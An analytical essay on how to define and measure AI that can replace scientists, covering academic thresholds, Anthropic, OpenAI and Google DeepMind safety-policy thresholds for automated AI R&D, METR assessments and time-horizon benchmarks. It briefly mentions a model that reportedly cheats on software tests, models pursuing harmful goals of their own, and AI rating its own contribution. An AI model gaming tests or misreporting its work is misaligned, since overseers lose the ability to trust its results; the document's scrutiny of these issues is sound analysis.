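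Two shorter definitions share the same name but set different thresholds. One requires the basic mental machinery for human-level reasoning about all the hard sciences. The other requires a machine to perform as well as a smart human across all the scientific work that people do in one hard science. A machine that did everything an excellent geologist does, and nothing else, would meet only the second definition. A machine that could reason about every science but couldn't operate any equipment might meet only the first. The definitions are equivalent only if thorough competence in one science carries over to the rest, which is far from certain for machines.

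In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Michael Timothy Bennett, a researcher at the Australian National University, counts a system as AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. The artificial scientist he describes can prioritise, plan and perform useful experiments. It would need its own motives, an ability to learn cause and effect, and a sense of when to stop exploring and use what it knows.

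Bennett's rule for comparing two systems is precise but awkward to apply. System A is more adaptable than system B if A can complete every task that B can, and more. Suppose a chemist can do tasks 1 to 100 and a machine can do tasks 2 to 10,000. The machine can do about a hundred times as many tasks, but neither set contains the other, so the rule doesn't rank either system above the other. If task 1 is noticing that a flask smells wrong, on a strict reading the machine has not matched the chemist. Bennett also describes intelligence as the ability to complete a wide range of tasks, which suggests a looser comparison that would rank the machine far above the chemist. His definition of AGI doesn't settle which comparison applies.

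Adaptability in this sense includes how quickly a system learns and how much energy it uses. Learning quickly matters in science because anything new comes with few examples, so a system that needs many will be of limited use at the edge of a field. Bennett also objects to judging software by itself, because a program's success depends on the hardware that runs it and the world it acts in. If he is right, anyone testing an artificial chemist has to test the robot arms and the electricity consumption along with the program.

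### The Nobel Turing Challenge

In *Artificial intelligence to win the Nobel Prize and beyond*, the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano (2016) challenged AI researchers to build a system whose discoveries would deserve a Nobel Prize in the biomedical sciences. According to King, participants at a London workshop took up the idea in February 2020. *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) sets out a fuller version, which covers science in general and has a deadline of 2050.

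Kitano's challenge has two parts. The system must do highly autonomous research and make discoveries at scale. It must also choose its research topics strategically and explain to people its discoveries, the reasoning behind them, and their likely effects on society. One spectacular result would not be enough, because Kitano wants a continuous flow of discoveries.

The Nobel Prize is only a symbol of the quality required, but Kitano suggests that a practical sign of success would be a warning to the Nobel committee that it might be about to mistake a machine for a human candidate. He thinks this could happen because people already take seriously the work of Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified inventor. A developer could give an AI scientist a similar invented identity.

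King's test drops the disguise and requires a log of what people contributed. The system must supply the decisive idea itself instead of retrieving it. The discovery must be new and important, and it must survive independent replication or, in mathematics, a check of the proof. The system must also report the limitations of its result and repeat the achievement on other problems. This is the better test because a complete log would expose hidden experts, who could help a disguised machine fool a committee.

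Kitano expects the machine to work differently from a human laureate. Scientists pick the hypotheses that look most significant, and may abandon a line of research because its first steps look dull. His AI scientist would generate and test hypotheses as exhaustively as possible, including unpromising ones. He admits that this is harder than mastering the board game Go, because the number of possible hypotheses is unlimited and testing one may take an expensive experiment. His plan therefore depends on fast, cheap robotic laboratories. He cites an analysis of more than 1,600 papers which found that commercial robots could already automate 86 to 89 per cent of the experimental protocols, although somebody would still have to connect the machines.

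People may stay in the system as specialists or supervisors. Kitano doubts that complete autonomy is possible, because the owner's intentions will always influence what the machine investigates.

### King's levels of autonomy

King offers a scale instead of a single threshold. Its six levels describe how far people intervene in the research.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
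| 0 | Only the calculations or searches that people request | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1 | One limited task, such as analysing data | Define the task, provide the inputs and interpret the result |
| 2 | Several linked tasks, perhaps including proposals for experiments | Control the research and intervene repeatedly |
| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments, analyses them and updates a model, all within a fixed question | Set the objective, the possible actions and the limits |
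| 4 | Runs a research programme in a broad field, including the choice of subsidiary questions | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5 | Identifies important problems, invents concepts and methods, and carries out long programmes | Take no part in the process of discovery |

Adam, the yeast robot, looks like a Level 3 system on these descriptions. It chose and ran its own experiments, but people had set the question and the kind of experiment.

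King says an evaluator should assign the level by watching what people do rather than by how the developer markets the system. The record should show who selected the problem, who supplied the key hypothesis, who dealt with failures and who interpreted the result. Supplying the central idea counts heavily against a system's autonomy, while replacing a bottle of reagent hardly matters. A system also deserves little credit for autonomy if experts quietly repair its reasoning.

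### Five choices behind every threshold

Each of these thresholds combines five choices: which human the machine must match, in how many fields, whether it must do physical work, how much help people may give it, and how much money and time it may use. Some authors leave a choice open, occasionally on purpose.

| Threshold | Reference human | Range of fields | Physical work | Human help | Cost and speed |
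|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | Everyone whose work advances science and technology | Enough to speed up technology, possibly only a few | Yes, if progress needs it | A small, limited set of tasks | Must speed up progress, by an unstated amount; no price limit |
| STEM-level AGI | A productive scientist with original ideas | One hard science or all of them, depending on the version | Yes in the fuller version, unclear in the "mental machinery" version | Unstated, but the machine does the whole of science | At least as productive as the scientist; no price limit |
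| Artificial scientist | A human scientist | As wide as the scientist could adapt to | Yes, it performs experiments | Little, since it needs autonomy and motives | Learning speed and energy count; no price limit |
| Nobel Turing Challenge | The best scientists | More than one problem | Central to Kitano's plan, but King accepts proofs | Supervision and some expert help | A steady flow of discoveries by 2050; no price limit |
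| King's levels | None | Wider at the higher levels | Running experiments, from Level 3 | Defines the levels | None |

PASTA is measured against an entire workforce, which makes it harder to reach than it sounds. If progress in a field depends on an idea that only a Nobel-level scientist would have, PASTA has to supply that idea as well as do the technicians' work. A system that made several great discoveries in immunology with the help of human specialists might meet Kitano's threshold and still be far from PASTA. Yet a system could in principle qualify as PASTA without doing any immunology. The thresholds therefore can't be put in a single order of difficulty.

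None of these thresholds sets a maximum price. In *When robots become researchers*, an article from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, Kitano predicts that an AI scientist will be "reasonably expensive", but the challenge doesn't require it to be affordable. King would measure how much reliable knowledge a system produces for its cost and compare this with human scientists and simpler algorithms. He insists on counting the whole research cycle, because a quick method of choosing experiments saves little if people then spend weeks troubleshooting them. But he reports efficiency separately, so it doesn't affect the autonomy level. One definition that does mention price, from an expert survey that Karnofsky uses for his forecasts, covers machines that do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers".

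Human help is the hardest of the five choices to judge from outside. A laboratory may keep people involved because the law or the danger of the work requires it, even if the machine could manage without them. Those people may not improve the results. King describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did better than the people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Adding people tended to lower performance when the AI alone was better than the people alone. To find out whether a machine needs human help, one would have to remove the people and see how the research changes.

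### A machine that does 90 per cent of a chemist's hours

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose a system alone does 36 hours of a chemist's 40-hour week, or 90 per cent, by reading, calculating, planning experiments, analysing data and writing. People spend the other four hours choosing the questions and handling the apparatus. The chemist earns 100,000 dollars a year and the system costs 200,000.

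The system clearly reaches King's Level 2, because it links several tasks and people intervene regularly. Whether it reaches Level 3 depends on what people do when they handle the apparatus. The machine is running its own experiments if people only refill reagents and free a stuck robot arm, but not if they set up every reaction by hand. Level 4 is also uncertain, because people might only ask for a cheaper catalyst and leave the machine to work out what to investigate, or they might choose each question along the way. Either way, the system fails Level 5, because people identify the problems.

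The system does not qualify as PASTA. Karnofsky gives AI that can propose experiments but not run them as an example of automation that falls short. But PASTA can be a collection of systems, so this one could become part of it if somebody combined it with a program that chose good questions and a robot that did the bench work.

The system also fails as an artificial scientist, since it plans experiments but does not prioritise or perform them. Even if it did, Bennett could conclude little from the 90 per cent figure, because the system might have learned from millions of chemistry papers but perform poorly in a new branch of the subject that has only twenty.

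Whether the system counts as STEM-level AGI is partly undecided. It fails the version that requires doing all the scientific work in one field. Its lack of hands may not matter under the version about mental machinery, since a chemist who cannot use their hands can still reason about chemistry. Its need for people to choose the questions is a bigger concern. It lacks some of the machinery if it cannot tell a promising question from a dull one, but it may lack none if its owners simply insist on deciding what they pay for. Success in chemistry also would not show that it could reason about all the other hard sciences.

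The system fails the second part of the Nobel Turing Challenge because it doesn't choose its own topics. It might or might not pass the first part, since Kitano allows the system to include human experts and the hours a machine works don't measure the importance of what it finds. Hours are a poor measure of scientific work in general, because choosing a question may take one afternoon a month and still determine whether the rest of the month's work was worthwhile.

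The system's cost doesn't affect which of these thresholds it passes, but it would matter a lot to an employer. One full-time chemist could supply the missing four hours for each of ten systems. Assuming equal quality, this group would do the work of ten chemists and cost 2.1 million dollars a year, while ten chemists would cost 1 million. A company would therefore hire chemists unless they were scarce or the machines worked much faster. If the price of each system fell to 20,000 dollars a year, the group would cost 300,000 dollars, and nine of the ten chemists could lose their jobs.

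If a robot took over the apparatus, the system would certainly reach Level 3 and come closer to every other threshold in the table. But if the robot were expensive, it might not replace anyone.

### Objections to the thresholds

Critics of PASTA note that its definition doesn't say how large the speed-up must be. Full automation might arrive so gradually that technology never accelerates by much. Computers already do calculations, simulations and illustrations that would have taken up an earlier scientist's whole week, and she might say that machines took over most of science long ago. Going from 90 to 99 per cent automation could also take years, while growth continued at its usual pace.

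A defender can reply that the size of the speed-up is a prediction about PASTA, and that a definition shouldn't assume what the argument is meant to show. Karnofsky gives separate reasons for expecting explosive progress, mainly that a shortage of minds currently limits innovation and that machines could copy themselves. One can check, without measuring growth, whether some set of systems can do everything that formerly required a human.

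This reply works for the phrase "everything that formerly required a human". It doesn't work for "needed to speed up", because which activities are needed depends on how large a speed-up one wants. AlphaFold presumably sped up parts of biology, although it automates almost none of the research cycle. An explosion would require automating nearly all of it. Karnofsky accepts that he has not shown in detail how machines could carry out every step without waiting for people or for slow experiments. It would be clearer to ask separately how much of research people still have to do and how fast technology is advancing, since people's share of the work could fall a long way before technology advanced any faster.

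A different objection is made to King's scale, that independence is not a merit. A machine that produces worthless papers without supervision would rank above one that found a new antibiotic under a chemist's guidance. King agrees that a Level 3 system may make an important discovery while a Level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. He therefore wants evaluators to report capability, reliability and scientific significance alongside the level. He also says that where the risks are high, a supervised system may be preferable to an unsupervised one with the same results. This seems to be a sufficient answer, since the scale is meant to show how much of the work people still do.

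The order of the levels is harder to defend. It is right only if machines take over running experiments before choosing problems. A system that picks excellent problems and invents new methods but leaves all the bench work to technicians would have the abilities that distinguish Level 5 but lack one that Level 3 requires. King could count the technicians' work as a minor intervention, like replacing the reagent bottle, but in some experiments the technician's skill decides whether there is a result. The levels also mix autonomy with breadth, which he intends to keep separate, because Level 3 involves one fixed question and Level 4 a broad domain. For a system with an unusual combination of abilities, the log of human interventions would be more informative than the level.

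The Nobel Turing Challenge seems to set its standard far too high. Each of the three science prizes can go to at most three people a year, so at most nine of the world's millions of researchers can win one. A machine could do the jobs of nearly all researchers without coming close to a prize. If a government waited for a machine to win before planning for unemployment among chemists, it would act much too late.

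Kitano replies that the prize exists to inspire people and provoke argument, and that he values a machine that keeps making discoveries. He doesn't claim that AI will make all the major ones. His method would also produce many ordinary findings, because nobody can reliably predict which will lead to something important. The work on conductive polymers that earned a Nobel Prize in 2000 began when an intern mistakenly used far too high a concentration of chemicals and the chemist Hideki Shirakawa noticed that a thin film had formed. A machine that deliberately tried extreme conditions might find more results of this kind, though most would lead nowhere. King similarly places scientific ability on a continuum from routine work to the rare capacity to transform a field, and expects AI scientists to be spread along it as people are.

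These are good reasons to keep the challenge as a research goal, but they don't make it a good measure of whether machines can replace scientists. STEM-level AGI is a better measure because it compares machines with a productive scientist rather than a laureate. Even this standard is demanding for the many people in laboratories who run experiments designed by others. A machine could take over much of their work while meeting none of the thresholds in the table except the lower levels of King's scale.

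## How do AI companies judge whether a system can replace their own researchers?

The thresholds in the previous section cover scientists in general. AI companies have written more precise ones for the people who build AI systems. Their work is AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Nearly all of it happens on the company's own computers, so a machine would not need hands to do it. The work is also unusually easy to observe, because those computers record who wrote each piece of code and who started each experiment.

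The companies also have a reason to define the thresholds precisely, because their safety policies attach duties to them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI that could automate research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now the company evaluates only AI R&D. Anthropic says this work probably suits current systems and is easier to assess, and that faster AI research alone could bring on the other dangers very quickly. Public benchmarks are of limited help because, as Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself*, they measure what a model can do but not how much it speeds up the people developing the next one.

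### The thresholds in the safety policies

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, a model can cross the threshold by passing either of two tests. It passes the substitution test if Anthropic's models could fully replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It passes the acceleration test if AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because of automation.

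Unlike the thresholds for scientists in general, the substitution test limits how much the system can cost, but the limit is high. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, a system that did her job for $2.5 million would pass, although few employers would replace her at that price. The test concerns what the models could do, so Anthropic could cross the threshold without dismissing anyone.

The acceleration test requires AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it observed over at least three generations of models before such help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, and that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

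Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If automation speeds up only the research, computing power still triples each year, so algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in one year (81 ÷ 3), which normally takes three years. In this example, AI would have to triple the speed of algorithmic progress to double the speed of progress overall. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

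The threshold used to be much lower. From March 2025 it had two levels, and the lower one was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy, and the current version has no threshold for replacing a junior researcher. The old level required Anthropic to show that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own, and a separate threshold now covers that risk.

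The July revision also ruled out a looser reading of the acceleration test. If progress would have slowed to half its usual rate but AI tools kept it constant, the tools would have doubled the pace. Anthropic would not count this, because the slowdown and the boost from AI might keep cancelling each other out. It wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and concedes that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

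Development could continue after a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. If a report covers a model above the threshold and Anthropic redacts so much that readers cannot judge the report's conclusions, an outside reviewer must see the fuller version and comment publicly. Anthropic recommends that every developer with a model above the threshold make a strong argument that thieves, users and the developer's own employees, including the chief executive, could not use it to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also argue that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations if other developers do not. It promises to delay development only in certain cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

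OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their thresholds differently. The table compares Anthropic's thresholds with those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

| Threshold | What a system has to do | What this measures | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Be able to replace all research staff at no more than about five times the cost | Replacement | Outside review of heavily redacted reports; delay in some cases |
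| Anthropic, acceleration | Double the rate of progress, plausibly through automation | Faster progress | The same |
| OpenAI, High | Help as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Assistance | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Be a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Ability or faster progress | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
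| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Have substantially sped up AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 | Faster progress | Stronger security |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Be able to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Replacement | Stronger security still |

A company whose rate of progress had doubled would meet Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold and perhaps Anthropic's, but it would fall far short of the fivefold speed-up at OpenAI's Critical level. None of the companies sets a required level of autonomy, such as a number of days' work without human help. Autonomy matters only because a system would need it to replace a whole research team.

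### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI also has research targets that are separate from its safety policy. In October 2025, Sam Altman predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached the first target. It uses "research intern" to mean a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

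Much of the evidence concerns how heavily researchers use agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. The median researcher was using more than 600 dollars' worth of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and those at the 90th percentile more than 7,000 dollars' worth. As eWeek points out, the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents. These figures don't show that agents could replace three researchers for every one who remains, because an agent may spend a day on something that nobody would have paid a person to do, or on work that the researcher throws away.

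The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of computing power had grown significantly too, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

OpenAI's data on success are more informative. It had an AI classifier judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the latest six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This share excludes tasks that the agents failed and those where the classifier was unsure of the outcome. OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so the tasks of a few days mentioned in its definition of an intern presumably need more than these do. The definition allows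 human direction, so frequent interventions don't refute OpenAI's claim, but they do mean that the "automated intern" is less autonomous than its name suggests.

OpenAI also looked at which parts of the research the agents do. It used a list of tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The list divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Between January and August, agents did more in every category, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring experiments. High-level planning remained a very small part of their output. People at OpenAI still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system.

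Agents have most clearly taken over from people in technical support. Researchers now post fewer requests for help to one of the company's main internal channels, and a team that used to hold office hours for troubleshooting has stopped because few people came. This saves time for researchers and the colleagues they used to ask, but the researchers still have their jobs.

The system planned for March 2028 would have a much wider role. OpenAI wants it to advance deep learning, the method behind current AI, and alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It could then help to improve its own successors. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) describes it as a system of many agents and quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who imagined "a whole research lab in a data center" that could work indefinitely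 and as coherently as people do. On King's scale, the intern is probably at Level 2, where people control the research and intervene repeatedly, and Pachocki's laboratory would be at Level 4 if people set only its broad goals. OpenAI still intends people to supervise it, so reaching the target would not by itself make every human researcher unnecessary.

### Code, agent hours and hiring

Companies also report how much of their code AI writes. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

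On rough figures, most of Claude's code adds to what engineers write rather than replacing it. If engineers used to produce 100 lines in some period and now ship 800, of which Claude writes 80 per cent, they still write 160 themselves, more than before. Claude's share of the code therefore does not show that it has replaced 80 per cent of the engineers. Much of the added code may also have little value. In October 2025 a writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code.

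The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that stay slow limit how much the whole can speed up. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem beyond engineering. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a human. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent the following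 spring.

Hiring is a more practical sign of which workers a company thinks it can do without. Junior positions fell from 27 to 9 per cent of Anthropic's technical hiring, and Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers put more weight on judgement and autonomy and less on technical expertise. This fits the idea that agents are taking over beginners' work, but the junior share can fall even if the company hires just as many juniors. A company that made 100 technical hires one year and 300 the next, with 27 juniors each time, would show the same drop. The change shows which skills Anthropic wants more of, but is weaker evidence that the company needs fewer people.

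### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index meant to measure automation more directly. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", able to complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy the solution.

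Anthropic used internal work records, including Slack messages, to estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work. None of the measured work had reached AL5, as The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports.

At AL4, a person still gives the instruction and supervises the work that the system "leads", whereas the leader of a project would ordinarily decide what it is for. A research manager might describe such a system as a capable junior colleague. The 26 per cent therefore measures how much work people can delegate, and is weak evidence of how many of those people Anthropic could do without.

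Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. Models can rate far more records than people could read, but they might give AI too much credit, for example by missing a researcher's decision to abandon an approach if that decision left little trace on Slack. They could also give AI too little credit, since people rarely write messages about routine work that an agent has completed without trouble. Having people rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings would show how large these errors are. If Anthropic used the same method throughout, the rise from almost nothing to a quarter is probably too large for rating errors alone to explain, though the exact percentage is less certain.

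### Has progress doubled?

In the same month, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible because one is about who does the work and the other is about how quickly the models improve.

If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads no longer took any human time, people would still have to do the other 74 per cent, so the same staff could finish 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times, as much as before. If Claude also halved the time people spend on the 64 per cent where it collaborates, and didn't help with the last 10 per cent, human time would fall to 42 per cent of what it was (32 plus 10), and output would rise to about 2.4 times its previous level. Both assumptions are generous, since supervising and reviewing take time. Even so, 2.4 is less than the threefold speed-up of algorithmic progress that Anthropic's own example would require.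 Experiments also have to wait for computing power, however quickly the agents write the code.

An outside estimate from November put Anthropic much closer to the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on work with the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A calculation from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, again with great uncertainty, and did not think that growth in computing power explained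 it.

The acceleration test in Anthropic's policy requires twice the rate of progress that the company would expect without significant help from AI. On a simple reading of METR's figures, AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, so the pace without it would have been about 1.2 times the old one. The actual pace, 1.9 times the old one, is about 1.6 times that. The central estimate would therefore fail the test, but the uncertainty range includes a pass. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. Its index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and may exaggerate how much the models have improved.

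Anthropic is much further from passing the substitution test. METR found that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants, and that progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous work, though there were signs that such work could soon matter more. If progress has nearly doubled with the models used mainly as assistants, a company could cross its AI R&D threshold while still needing nearly all its researchers.

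### What outsiders have been able to verify

In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's case about the risks of automated research, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objects that Anthropic overlooked the chance that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. METR also doubted that surveying staff about their productivity was useful, because its own research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

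Later figures support that doubt. In informal Slack polls in October, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Staff had earlier estimated a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that Mythos's effect was equivalent to each person working about 1.55 times faster, or 1.75 times faster for research engineering alone. The writer had low confidence in these numbers, but thought that well-informed employees would also choose a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Employees may correctly judge that a particular task takes a twelfth of the time but still greatly overestimate the effect on their whole job.

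METR's November assessment rests on much better access. Anthropic let the evaluators interview staff and see sensitive data on training and computing power, including the scores of unreleased models. The public can check very little of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk. The 1.9 is also hard to reproduce from public data. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted its index from a public one but added many internal benchmarks, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

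Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said explaining the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the methods secret, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgement. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its policy.

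The figures for OpenAI's intern have had less outside scrutiny. OpenAI has described its methods publicly, but it made the measurements itself, and outsiders cannot inspect the sessions its classifier judged. Anthropic plans to go further by placing evaluators from several organisations inside the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they are to have access to systems and data comparable to employees' access. They could then rate a sample of the work records themselves and check whether Claude's ratings of its own contribution are fair.

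## How could one test whether a machine can do a scientist's work?

The companies' records show how much work researchers hand to machines, but not whether the machines could do the research without them. Finding that out requires tests, preferably ones that outsiders can repeat. The possible tests range from exams that take seconds to mark to experiments on whole laboratories that would last a year or more. Tests that cover more of the research cycle usually cost more and are harder to score.

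### Exam questions and published papers

An exam question has an answer that somebody already knows, so marking is quick and cheap. A good score shows that a machine has learned the subject and can reason about it for a page or so. OpenAI's FrontierScience, released in December 2025, gives some indication of how well this ability transfers to research. It combines short questions in the style of the science olympiads with longer problems that scientists wrote to resemble pieces of their own research. GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, scored 77 per cent on the olympiad questions and 25 per cent on the research problems. Even the research problems don't test whether a machine can choose a question, since a scientist has picked each one and knows roughly what a good answer contains.

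Reproducing a published study tests more of the research cycle. In PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, an AI agent receives a machine-learning paper and must reproduce its results by writing the code and running the experiments, without seeing the original code. The test covers 20 papers, whose authors helped divide the work into 8,316 separately graded items. The best agent at launch earned 21 per cent of the marks. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning reached 41 per cent after 48 hours. The launch scores of both benchmarks are too old to indicate how well the models of late 2026 would do. Even a high score on PaperBench wouldn't show that an agent can discover which ideas work, as the original researchers had to, because the agent gets that information from the paper.

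### How METR measures a time horizon

Testers who use research tasks without a published solution need a way to measure how hard each task is. METR uses the time a skilled person takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *time horizon* as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with 50 per cent success.

METR measures the length of a task by how long people take to complete it. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours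 long (the square root of 2 × 8). For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate.

The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The curve is logistic, and one can write it as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, P(t) is the agent's chance of completing it, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is h, because the fraction is 1/(1 + 1) when t equals h. For the 80 per cent horizon, (t/h)ᵇ has to equal 1/4, so if b is 1, that horizon is a quarter of h.

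Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview roughly fits that case. Its 50 per cent horizon is at least 16 hours, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80 per cent horizon at about 4 hours. If the same curve held at higher reliability, its 99 per cent horizon would be 16 hours divided by 99, or about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and one broken task could distort the result. The ten-minute figure is therefore only an extrapolation, but it supports Marcus's complaint, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a 50 per cent standard leaves out reliability. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, and it may well be right, but they would start from a far lower level.

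The 16 hours in a 16-hour horizon is the time the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

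### The latest figures, and why the longest are unreliable

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the 50 per cent horizon as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The growth over three years is far too large to be a measurement error, but the last figure is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR treats anything above 16 hours as unreliable, so the result for Mythos Preview is best read as "at least 16 hours". The 80 per cent figure for Mythos Preview is probably more usable, because the suite has more tasks of around four hours.

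The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. With five tasks, solving one more raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the times recorded for people are more often guesses for long tasks than for short ones. Improving the data by having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time, even if none of them failed.

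Small statistical choices matter more as models run out of tasks they can't do. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and barely changed older ones. The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with a flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A steady doubling of the horizon therefore need not mean steady progress, because going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

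### Tidy tasks and real research

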